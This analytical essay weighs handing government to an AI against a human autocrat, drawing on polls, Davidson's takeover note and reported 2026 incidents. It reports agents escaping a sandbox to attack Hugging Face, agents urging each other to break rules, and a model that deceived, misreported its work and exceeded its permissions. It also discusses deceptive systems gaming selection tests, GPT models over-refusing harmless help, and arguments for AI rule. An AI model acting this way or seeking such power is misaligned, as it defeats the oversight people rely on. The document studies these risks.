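Recent American polls have better samples but ask about the subject less directly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The participants came from a randomly recruited panel, so they are much closer to a cross-section of the country than volunteers on a website. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave those answers.

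The same poll gives some evidence that distrust of politicians does not lead to a wish for AI government. Thirty-nine per cent of adults said they trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, but only about a fifth of the sample did not give human control a high priority. Even if that entire fifth trusted neither party, close to half of those who trusted neither party must still have given human control a high priority.

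But the question left open which humans would be in control. The world's most powerful AI system would be under human control even if Calder alone commanded it. People who fear him and people who support him could both answer "extremely important", the first group imagining control by courts and engineers and the second imagining control by Calder. So the poll is good evidence that Americans do not want AI to escape control, but weak evidence about what they would choose if the person in control were a tyrant.

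CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September, in which most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Someone with both fears has reason to distrust Calder's use of the system and also to distrust the system in his place. A Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters from 28 February to 2 March 2026 found that 52 per cent were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, and 47 per cent were not.

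Answers about particular decisions show a difference between accepting AI's advice and giving it the final say. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) dates from 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his deadline. It found that 79 per cent of Americans thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The figure was 81 per cent among both Democrats and Republicans. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 34 per cent would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and 26 per cent would let it assist with parole decisions. Katherine Ognyanova, a researcher on the survey, said that people can accept AI having some part in such decisions but do not want it to have the last word.

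Morning Consult's respondents were also thinking about present systems. Three-quarters said AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Some might change their minds about a system with a long record of good decisions, although those who answered "never" to the Global Dialogues question had already been told to assume the AI was accurate.

### Choosing an algorithm in an experiment

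Survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them. Experiments can partly fix this by giving people something to lose. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants earned tokens worth money from a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence puzzle, so that they could reasonably disagree about what a fair division would be. They were then paired up, and each chose either an algorithm or a human stranger with nothing to gain from the decision to divide the pair's tokens.

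Participants chose the algorithm about 64 per cent of the time. Afterwards, they were slightly more satisfied with decisions made by a human, even after accounting for how the tokens were divided. They reacted worst to divisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness. These made up 13 per cent of the algorithm's decisions and 3 per cent of the humans', because the algorithm decided separately about each kind of token.

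The 64 per cent figure is limited evidence that people prefer an algorithm to a person. The study had only 212 participants, 98 per cent of them students, and they earned less than nine euros on average. More importantly, the algorithm used the answers of 506 people who had been asked what a fair division would be. If three-quarters of them would have left a pair's tokens alone, the algorithm left them alone three-quarters of the time. The researchers told participants that it relied on a survey of several hundred people. So participants were choosing between one stranger's judgement and something like a public vote, and anyone might prefer the vote without especially liking machines.

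The gap between choosing the algorithm and being satisfied with it also matters when handing control to an AI. Someone who agrees in advance to be ruled by an AI may like its decisions less than the same decisions from a person, and their support would then have to last through years of decisions they dislike.

In other settings, whether people prefer an algorithm or a human depends a good deal on the details. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, people chose an algorithm over a human 52.2 per cent of the time across several common situations, and how the algorithm worked affected their choice. That result doesn't fit a general dislike of algorithms or a general preference for them.

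Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published an experiment in 2020, with 572 participants, that compared three ways of making decisions in the European Union: politicians alone, an AI system alone, and politicians working with an AI system. Participants thought the existing arrangement, politicians alone, gave citizens the most say. They rated politicians with AI support as highly as politicians alone on both the process of deciding and the resulting policies. They tended to see an AI that decided alone as illegitimate, meaning that they did not accept its authority. As in the later surveys, people did not mind much if politicians consulted an AI, but they objected to an AI replacing politicians.

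### Better service and less control

Even AI that only does routine government work can make people feel that they have lost control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work on taxes, welfare and bail. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, while others had AI doing it and explained the advantages. The rest explained the advantages of AI but also warned that the government would become dependent on it, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could properly see how it reached them.

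When people were told only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. But their sense of control fell by 0.36 points on another seven-point scale, measured with statements such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". A person can therefore think that the government works better and that she has less say over it. These are roughly the ways an instrumental and a procedural democrat would describe the same change.

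The warnings had much larger effects. When people read about dependence, the average score for loss of control rose from 4.14 to 5.43, and the share scoring above the middle of the scale from 45 to 82 per cent. Trust in government fell below its level in the all-human description. Depending on the warning, between 66 and 71 per cent wanted the state to use less AI.

Part of this is unsurprising, because anything looks worse after a paragraph about its faults. No one read a matching paragraph about officials who take bribes or lose files, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether people would still prefer officials if reminded of the faults of both. The result for the purely favourable description is more informative, because people who read it still felt that some control had gone.

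Wuttke and colleagues fear what they call "failure by success". A government brings in AI for routine work and services improve, so it hands over more. Its own staff lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and by the time the public notices the dependence, it is hard to reverse. The experiment tested reactions at a single sitting, so it did not show this happening over time, but the possibility raises a problem for the staged handoff that Bentham's Bulldog recommends. Successful trials on low-stakes work would give people good reason to trust the systems' competence, but people would learn little from them about how it would feel, or what they would lose, if they could not take control back.

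### When the human alternative is bad

Most of these studies compare AI with ordinary officials, but the case for a handoff starts from a much worse alternative. Some evidence suggests that this makes a difference. Noah Castelo found that people's reluctance to rely on algorithms shrinks when they think the human decision-makers are corrupt. Yochanan Bigman and co-authors ran four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they emphasised racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes, more people preferred to have an algorithm decide which patients to treat first.

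The money-sharing experiment in *Ruled by robots* suggests otherwise. Chugunova and Luhan gave some participants a reason to suspect favouritism by revealing which of two paintings each participant and the human decision-maker preferred. In earlier research, differences this trivial had led people to favour their own group. But the algorithm's share of the choices hardly changed, rising from 63.3 to 63.9 per cent, and it was about the same whether or not participants shared the decision-maker's taste.

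I do not think this is strong evidence against Castelo and Bigman. A stranger who prefers another painting poses little threat, and the decision-maker gained nothing by being unfair. People who expect a doctor to neglect them because of their race, or an official to demand a bribe, fear a specific wrong. Calder is a worse threat, since he has already ignored court orders. It is reasonable to expect more support for an AI under him than in a poll about community decisions in ordinary times.

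How much higher is unclear, because triage and permits are narrow decisions, and an algorithm that allocates hospital beds doesn't command the hospital's guards. People who want to take a decision away from a corrupt official may also want a court, an auditor or a different official to make it. Dissatisfaction with representatives is common. The OECD's *The evolution of trust in the national legislature and its drivers* reports that only 36 per cent of respondents thought that legislatures do well at balancing the interests of different regions and groups. But most people who are disappointed in their legislature still expect its replacement to consist of people, and the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that most people remain sceptical of AI in public agencies too.

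### Albania's AI minister

Albania has tried something that sounds like government by AI. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a chatbot named Diella as a minister and said it would take over decisions about public tenders, so that nobody could bribe the people who award them. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) called Diella the world's first AI minister and presented the appointment alongside the Global Dialogues finding about trust in chatbots and officials.

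The appointment is weak evidence of what Albanians would choose. Rama announced Diella's promotion after his party had won the May election, and Albanians never voted on it separately. The appointment is better evidence that a head of government thought the idea would be popular, or at least good publicity.

Diella's appointment also did not clearly hand control to an AI. Diella had begun earlier that year as an assistant on the government's online services portal. The National Agency for Information Society, a state body, had developed it with Microsoft, and the decree that created the new government made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it worked. If control belongs to whoever prevails in a disagreement, a prime minister who can change or remove the system still has control, even if he calls it a minister.

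In December 2025 Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors accused the agency's director and deputy director of rigging tenders, and a court placed both under house arrest. The accusations were unproven and did not concern decisions by Diella. But the appeal of an AI minister was that it could not take a bribe. Albanians who trusted Diella because they distrusted officials were still relying on officials, and an AI that cannot be bribed offers only partial protection if the people who build it, configure it and supply its data can be.

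### What a poll for the Calder case would have to ask

Nobody in these surveys, or in Diella's case, was asked to choose between an AI ruler and a human ruler who would misuse power. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025 and found that almost none of them covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Researchers had asked about medical diagnosis, driverless cars, facial recognition and AI in general. Biały and colleagues also note that studies often use words such as trust, attitude and acceptance interchangeably, although someone can be willing to use a system without trusting it, especially if they have no other choice.

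The directors' poll would be more exact if it described the same AI to everyone and varied the alternative at random, so that some people compared the AI with an ordinary elected government, some with a president who ignores the courts, and some with the rival state. The difference between the groups would show how much of the support for the AI was opposition to someone else. The poll could also vary whether voters could take the power back after five years, since people in the existing studies care a great deal about being able to reverse a decision. It would have to include withholding the system and sharing control of it as options, because a poll that offered only Calder or the AI would count everyone who wanted neither as a supporter of one or the other.

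The answers would still be open to doubt. Nobody has lived under an AI with reliably good values, so respondents would have to imagine one, and some would instead judge the chatbots they already use. People who fear Calder might not tell a telephone interviewer that they want him out. Opinions formed in a crisis can also change within months, while a handoff might be very hard to undo. Even if a clear and lasting majority wanted the handoff, that would not settle whether they could rightfully impose it on those who voted against it.

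I suspect such a poll would find far more support for the AI than the 3.7 per cent who named it as their ideal, perhaps a third or more if people believed that Calder would otherwise rule for life. I also expect much of that support would move to withholding or shared control if the poll offered them, because people who want a human to make the final call would then have a way to stop Calder without giving that up.

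## Whether an AI or a human with total power would do more harm

Anyone who would rather live under an AI than under Calder expects the AI to treat them better. Writers who have examined that expectation mostly compare a takeover by a person using AI with a takeover by an AI acting for itself. A handoff differs from both because people choose the AI, but much of the reasoning about takeovers still applies.

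In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by humans. Davidson, who also co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, calls the piece a rough research note and spends much of it giving reasons to doubt his conclusion.

### Why a human might be worse

Davidson compares how people and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors when these traits helped them survive and reproduce. People also learn that they can get away with some bad behaviour, because nobody can watch them constantly or read their thoughts. Developers can monitor an AI throughout its training and reward it for honesty and kindness far more consistently than anyone could reward a person. He thinks the results were already visible in the chatbots of early 2025, which he found more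 patient, honest and selfless than people.

A little experimental evidence supports this. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of Davidson's *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* collected studies in which language models played economic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 per cent of the time and human players about 37 per cent. In a game about donating to strangers, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate reliably, while groups of GPT-4o agents stopped cooperating altogether. The commenter added that the models had nothing to lose because they could not spend the money. The studies also tested old models in situations very unlike ruling a country.

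The people who seize power are also unlikely to be typical. Davidson expects them to score high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. Some would want revenge, and a few would enjoy hurting people. An AI with strange goals might push people aside to achieve them, but it would have no obvious motive to torment anyone, and developers will try not to train one into it.

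Davidson accepts that bad people are often cruel for practical reasons, such as keeping rivals down, and that these reasons weaken for someone who already has total power and plenty of everything. But total power also removes practical reasons for kindness. A dictator with capable AI no longer has to keep farmers and soldiers alive and fairly content, because the AI can do their work.

He also gives a good deal of weight to competence. An AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely capable, so it should be less likely to blunder into a catastrophe, for instance by mishandling an enemy's threat. This is a weaker reason to prefer AI rule than it seems because, as he points out, a human ruler who followed an AI's advice would avoid the same blunders.

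### What a takeover says about the AI

The comparisons so far are between people and AI systems in general, but only some of each would seize power. If an AI takes over, its developers have failed to make it safe in at least one important way, and they may have failed in others. So it isn't reasonable to picture it as a friendly chatbot with more power.

Davidson thinks this matters more for AI than for people because we know much less about what AI systems will value. Most people want happiness, friendship and games, even if some also want terrible things. An AI might care about something that seems worthless to us. He thinks this is unlikely because people and AI systems, in his view, learn similar concepts. But he accepts that the range of possible AI values is wider.

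He is also wary of judging future systems by the chatbots he likes. Developers trained those chatbots largely on human ratings of how helpful, harmless and honest they were. He expects later systems to get most of their training from automated tasks such as writing software, where a program checks whether the AI succeeded. That could teach an AI to make steady progress, dislike running out of time and badly want to solve hard problems. These drives aren't cruel, but an AI with little else might fill the future with things no human would value. He suggests training software-writing AI in simulated companies instead, where it would have to deal with colleagues and customers and would sometimes get feedback on how it treated them.

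### A worked example

The effect of looking only at those who seize power is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose every possible ruler has a score for how good their values are by ordinary human standards. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of people score between −1 and 1. AI systems have a higher mean, 0.5, but also a larger standard deviation, 2, because the results of training are hard to predict. If only those who score below −1 seize power, then 16 per cent of the humans and 23 per cent of the AI systems do so.

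On a bell curve, the average below a cut-off is the mean minus the spread times a factor that depends only on the share below the cut-off. The factor is about 1.53 for the lowest 16 per cent and 1.33 for the lowest 23 per cent. Humans who seize power therefore average 0 − 1 × 1.53, or about −1.5, and AI systems that do so average 0.5 − 2 × 1.33, or about −2.2. So the AI systems that seize power are worse on average than the humans who do, even though AI systems as a whole are better on average than humans.

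Davidson drew a graph of this kind and then said it wasn't quite right. He thinks that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their restraint and less on how good their ultimate goals are. By restraint he means a commitment to cooperating and to respecting the law and other people's freedom. An AI that wanted to end disease but lacked restraint might seize power to do it. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the AI lacked restraint, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

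In the example, suppose that the same shares seize power, but that they are the ones with the least restraint. How bad their values are now depends on the correlation between restraint and goodness, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The reduction from the mean is multiplied by that correlation. If it is 0.8 for humans, those who seize power average 0 − 0.8 × 1.53, or about −1.2. If it is 0.3 for AI systems, those that seize power average 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 × 1.33, or about −0.3. Now the AI systems are better on average even among those who seize power.

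| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average goodness overall | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spread | 1 | 2 |
| Share who seize power | 16% | 23% |
| Average among them if low goodness decides | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Average among them if low restraint decides | −1.2 | −0.3 |

The reversal depends heavily on the two correlations. If the human correlation is 0.8, the AI systems stay ahead as long as theirs is below about 0.65. If both correlations are equal, the AI systems are ahead only when that value is below about 0.44.

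Nobody has measured either correlation. Davidson expects a low one in AI because restraint may be hard to train for reasons that don't apply to good values. Some researchers think that a capable agent will naturally tend to resist correction, whatever its goals. But the correlation could be higher because the same company trains both traits with much the same methods, and a company that is careless about one is probably careless about the other.

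The averages also don't show how common the worst outcomes are. Under the second set of assumptions, about 8 per cent of the AI systems that seize power score below −3, compared with less than 1 per cent of the humans. If −3 is roughly the score at which everyone dies, someone could accept every number in the table and still prefer the human, who is less likely to cause that outcome.

### How hard it is to give an AI good values

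Several people who replied to Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong thought the comparison depended on how hard alignment is. One commenter agreed with him if alignment is easy and disagreed if it is hard. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy if developers kept to the methods behind the early chatbots. But developers were already moving towards training that rewards an AI for results, which the commenter expected to make alignment much harder.

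Another commenter argued that training can't separate good systems from bad ones once they are clever enough. An AI with worthless goals that understands it is in training will behave as kindly as possible until it can take over, so it earns the same rewards as an AI that really is kind. Someone who holds this view already expects the AI's values to be bad, and would learn little about them from a takeover.

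One commenter also questioned Davidson's belief that AI systems will care about things people can recognise. Researchers have often found that a trained system learned a goal its makers did not intend. In one example from the thread, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers. People can still understand that goal, and another commenter pointed out that an AI can learn the wrong goal and still have one that humans understand. The first commenter agreed but expected the mistaken goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise, and admitted having no strong evidence for this.

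Some of the dispute was about which cases matter. If a developer barely fails to align its AI, the AI will probably still have some human values, so its takeover might be much less bad than the average AI takeover. The directors in the Calder case might be in that position if their system is nearly good enough to trust, but they might also be far from it without knowing.

Other commenters argued that the harm from human control depends on which people get it. If a developer keeps a powerful AI out of use but guards it badly, whoever steals it will control it, and one commenter expected that to be worse than a typical AI takeover. With good security, a better group of people would be in control. The directors therefore can't count on a better outcome than Calder by withholding their system unless they can also prevent its theft.

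Davidson's readers disagreed about what his arguments supported. One thought the title led people to expect a stronger claim than the text made, and concluded from the same arguments that human takeover would be better in expectation than AI takeover, though with a lot of uncertainty.

### Extinction and dictatorship

In the longest exchange, which was about extinction, one commenter argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to kill everyone, since almost no competent human wants human extinction, while an AI with unpredictable goals might kill people in pursuit of nearly anything. Another replied that we can't infer from history what a human with unlimited power would do, because no human has ever had it, and conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. The second commenter thought that if Hitler could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he preferred,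 he might well have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity, which would have been about as bad as extinction.

The first commenter thought these outcomes were extremely different, because as long as some people are alive, their descendants may one day live in a better society, and extinction ends that possibility. The commenter also thought that even a cruel ruler would want other people to exist, if only to see them afraid. The second commenter expected AI companions to satisfy such a ruler just as well.

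Someone else in the thread argued that people could recover from all but the worst human takeovers, because a dictator ages and dies, and other people can influence him. Someone replied that anyone who seized power would ask his AI how to keep it. He might become practically immortal, or build defences that no assassin could get past. The first person accepted this but still thought a human would be easier to outlast than a superintelligent AI.

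The argument for recovery is strongest while the ruler is still an ordinary human who depends on other people. Calder depends on them now, and might for some years after he got the system, but he would depend on them less and less as it took over the work of his police and civil service. He would also rule only one country, at least at first, so some governments and exiles would be beyond his reach. An AI that turned against people might not be limited to one country.

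But another commenter said that extinction could be preferable to living under someone willing to inflict severe suffering, and Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AIs to torture people. Others suggested that a human dictator would do the most harm to the people he could see and would care little about distant places. If so, Calder would do the most harm to his own citizens.

A human takeover could also turn into an AI takeover. To rule without other people's help, Calder would have to trust the system with his police, his army and his own safety, and he would have few people left to check on it. If its values were bad, it could then remove him. So the risk of giving Calder total power includes some of the risk of AI takeover.

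### When people choose the AI

In Davidson's comparison, the strongest point against AI is that seizing power is evidence that an AI lacks restraint. That point doesn't apply in a handoff, where the AI is given power rather than seizing it. An AI picked at random from the worked example would score 0.5 on average, compared with −0.3 or −2.2 for one that seized power.

The directors wouldn't pick a system at random, though. They would choose one because it did well in tests, gave persuasive answers and behaved as they hoped. This should improve matters if their tests track good values. If test results correlate with goodness at 0.5, a system from the top tenth would have an average score of about 2.3. But if the correlation is −0.3, because deceptive systems are better at passing while honest ones admit their faults, the average falls to about −0.6, which is worse than picking at random.

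The second possibility is serious because a system that wanted power would have a strong reason to do well on the test. It could act modest and promise to give the power back. Persuasiveness is useful in a ruler, but it is poor evidence of good values and makes all other evidence harder to judge.

The makers' preferences can distort the choice even if the AI deceives nobody. The directors might reject versions that criticised the company or favoured taxing it more, and believe they were correcting errors. They would end up with a ruler that agreed with them about most things, and they would probably see that agreement as evidence that it was wise. Letting citizens vote on which version to use would reduce this bias but give more weight to how charming each version was.

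A very restrained system might also refuse the job. One commenter on Davidson's note asked Claude Sonnet 3.6, a 2024 model, whether a more powerful version of itself would act as a temporary guardian in a world government. It answered that it would be extremely hesitant to take direct power but would do so if convinced this was truly necessary to prevent a catastrophe. That is a sensible answer, but ambitious people have given it too, and a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how a later model would act. If the directors tried to install their system overnight, a system that accepted would be helping with a takeover. Its acceptance would then be some evidence against it, and part of the selection problem would return.

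The directors also know more about Calder than they would about a random member of his group, because they have two years of evidence about him in office, including the journalists he has kept in prison. They may know he is bad, but the range of things he might do is narrower than for a system nobody has seen in power. It is reasonable for them to prefer the system only if they have good evidence that its values are much better than his, and calling it "aligned" is not evidence of that.

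### How far anyone could trust a system in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate, got online and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The company called the incident a "warning shot".

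The agents don't seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. A Hugging Face employee who helped to write its account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to pass the test, and many of the exercises they were stuck on may have had no solution. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some took greater risks as they put more effort into it. During the main model's training, OpenAI had unintentionally reinforced attempts to get around the limits of the test environment.

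This fits fairly well with Davidson's worry that training on amoral tasks might produce drives such as a keen desire to solve hard problems. It also fits his claim that malice is more likely in humans, but Hugging Face was still hacked even though malice was absent.

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to study the agents' reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. The researchers worked at OpenAI for only six days in total, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, although they said they flagged any important removals.

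The agents knew that breaking into another company's computers was wrong, and this matters a great deal for a handoff. If asked beforehand whether it was acceptable, they might well have given the right answer. Good answers about ethics are among the easiest evidence for the directors to collect, but the agents' behaviour shows that such answers can be a poor guide to what an AI will do under pressure.

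Refusal was also rare. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on LessWrong asked for the name of an agent that had declined to take part so that people could honour it. OpenAI found that agents often did not distrust goals from other agents. When one agent hesitated over unauthorised code, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. This weakens the case for having several AI systems check one another in government, though these agents all came from one company, and systems from different developers might influence each other less.

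OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening, despite having better access to the agents than anyone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI said that one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but that the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about it. The directors in the Calder case might likewise sincerely believe that their system had never misbehaved, and be wrong because warning signs that others had noticed never reached them.

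The second piece of evidence comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October but shelved in September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its permissions without asking. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

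Persistence seems to trade off against restraint. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks and worse at staying within users' limits. A government would want both qualities in an AI, which would be useless if it gave up whenever a budget was hard to balance and dangerous if it ignored the legislature to balance it.

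Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. In simulated cyber exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, it carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. Sometimes Astra reasoned that an action was off limits but took it anyway, arguing that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

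None of these systems tried to seize a country. The agents in July included an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and they were working with reduced safeguards on a test that asked them to hack. OpenAI's testing also caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before release. But a case for handing control to an aligned AI needs positive evidence that the AI is aligned, and developers could not supply it in 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

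The same evidence counts against giving the system to Calder. An AI that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it has done is not operator-aligned either, so it might not obey him as he demands. If he told it to keep order in the capital and would not accept failure, it might do things that even he had not asked for, and he might learn of them only after everyone else had.

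## The argument that an AI would decide better

No developer could show in 2026 that its most capable system had good values. Bentham's Bulldog says people should normally wait until somebody can, and his June 2026 essay is mainly about what they should do then. His argument has four steps:

1. AI systems could surpass people in virtue, in intellectual competence and in speed.
2. Systems that did so would make better high-stakes decisions than people.
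3. How good those decisions are matters more than who makes them.
4. So people should pass most high-stakes decisions to such systems, once the systems meet six conditions.

On virtue, he contrasts evolution with deliberate training, much as Davidson does. He sees no fixed limit on how virtuous an AI system could become, and already finds current models kinder and more reflective than people. He writes that Claude isn't coherent enough to be president, but that if it were, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

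He argues that an AI's competence and speed will matter because future decisions will be so hard. In a world with superintelligence, somebody will have to divide up the resources of space without starting a ruinous race for them, and stop small groups from using new technology to threaten whole civilisations. Some threats may also develop faster than humans can respond.

An AI can act fast without having the final say, though. A legislature could decide in advance what an AI should do if the electricity grid starts to fail, and the AI could then do it in milliseconds. Legislators can't write instructions for emergencies that nobody has imagined, so speed is still some reason to give an AI control. But much of the hurry would come from AI systems speeding up research and responding to one another, and a country that had delegated less to them might have less need to rush.

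Greater intelligence may also help more with some decisions than others. In an interview with Lawfare, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed why AI can remove the noise and bias from human judgement but can't predict a revolution or even a coin toss. People can't predict revolutions either, so an AI might still do better than a cabinet, but its advantage may be small when a decision depends on such events.

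Bentham's Bulldog argues that results matter more than who decides. He points out that few people object to denying children the vote, and that nobody wants people who know nothing about cancer to help choose which treatments to develop. He adds that most voters know little about what they are voting on. The cancer example is not enough to support his claim, because patients can refuse the drugs that specialists choose to develop, whereas a government's decisions also bind the people who object to them.

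He also thinks the stakes are too high for the value of taking part to decide the question. He guesses that a future serving a fair compromise among reasonable values would be worth less than a tenth as much as one in which everything serves the correct moral values. If people keep control, he expects a future that nobody steers towards any particular moral values, and he guesses that it would be worth less than a tenth as much as the compromise. If these guesses are right, human control would lose more than 99 per cent of what the future could be worth, and almost any loss of democracy would be small by comparison.

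The argument depends mostly on those two guesses. Someone who thinks people would secure half of the possible value has far less reason to give up their vote. The guesses are also about the very long run, including distant space and vast numbers of digital minds, whereas the directors in the Calder case are deciding who will command the police next month.

A more practical reason to distrust human judgement is its record. Nearly every past society practised some cruelty that most of its members accepted, such as slavery or the torture of prisoners, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. This is a good reason to expect serious errors today, but a weaker reason to take decisions away from people, because the victims of past errors often helped to end them by gaining a say. Enslaved people and women without the vote knew things about their situation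 that their rulers had reasons not to learn. A wise AI might learn such things by asking, but people would have to rely on it to ask.

### How well current models reason about ethics

Philosophers have begun to test whether AI systems are as good at ethics as the argument requires them to become. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar writes that models now probably reason about morality better than the median human. In one benchmark, philosophers wrote marking schemes for analysing moral dilemmas, and the best models scored about 60 to 70 per cent. Nobody knew what a human would have scored, so Lazar and a colleague had models write marking schemes and compared these with the experts'. The models' performance rose to as much as 89 per cent in that comparison, and Lazar thinks their schemes were clearer than the experts'.

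The researcher known as davidad goes further, claiming in a forum *Dialogue* that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models came to understand what it means to be good, whereas earlier ones had only mirrored human values.

Even if he is right, a system can understand what is good and not do it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had recognised that the attack was unethical. Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise moral reasons from the disposition to act on them. He observes that people who want to behave better don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the quickest way. He says that his own team has mostly studied the ability to recognise moral reasons.

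In one experiment, Lazar's team asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in cases where helping would harm nobody. The team also included cases in which the model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. xAI's Grok was just as undiscriminating, but it erred toward helping and agreed to many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished the cases better. An AI ruler that behaved like the GPT models might enforce one of Calder's unlawful decrees as readily as a court order to free the journalists.

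### Checking the six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog wants a system to meet six conditions before it takes over most critical decisions. He suggests professional philosophers could judge its philosophical aptitude but mostly doesn't say who would check the other conditions, so the other checkers in this table are only likely candidates.

| Condition | What he asks for | Who might check | What could go wrong |
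|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence of no hidden aims, from good behaviour when the system could misbehave or from study of its inner workings | The developer and outside auditors | A patient system behaves well until it has power |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, including some views that people don't hold | Professional philosophers | Philosophers disagree about the answers |
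| No lock-in | Willingness to change its values in response to evidence | Researchers who retest it over the years | It changes for bad reasons, or only claims to be open |
| Coherence | Preferences that stay stable unless it finds a good reason to change them | Researchers who run repeated tests | Stable preferences can also be bad ones |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for each decision it takes over | Experts in each field | Experts can't grade answers they don't understand |
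| Testing | Success in low-stakes work, then a period of advising on high-stakes decisions | Companies, governments and the public | Good conduct under supervision may not last without it |

He is confident that people will eventually be able to check alignment, since in 500 years we will either know whether the AI is aligned or be dead. A superintelligent AI with bad aims could probably kill or disempower everyone, so our survival would be evidence that its aims were good. But this inference holds only if the AI already has the power to do great harm and has no reason to wait until it has more power.

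Readers who commented on the essay on Forethought's website doubted that anyone could check an AI's moral judgement. One of them posted a criticism of the essay that they had asked an AI to write, in which the AI called verification the fatal flaw. Philosophers disagree on the hardest moral questions, so there are no agreed answers to check an AI's answers against. Another reader doubted that a system with no body and no risk of extinction could understand what was at stake for people.

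An AI's skill at philosophy matters even to people with no interest in moral theory. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that philosophy is central to how we extend our concepts to new situations, which AI systems will have to do a lot. For example, if a law forbids the police to search a home without a warrant, and an AI can work out what happens inside from the electricity meter, somebody has to decide whether that counts as a search.

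In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a sequel to the essay, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. People can usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so one of his proposals is to have philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning rather than their conclusions until the systems are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

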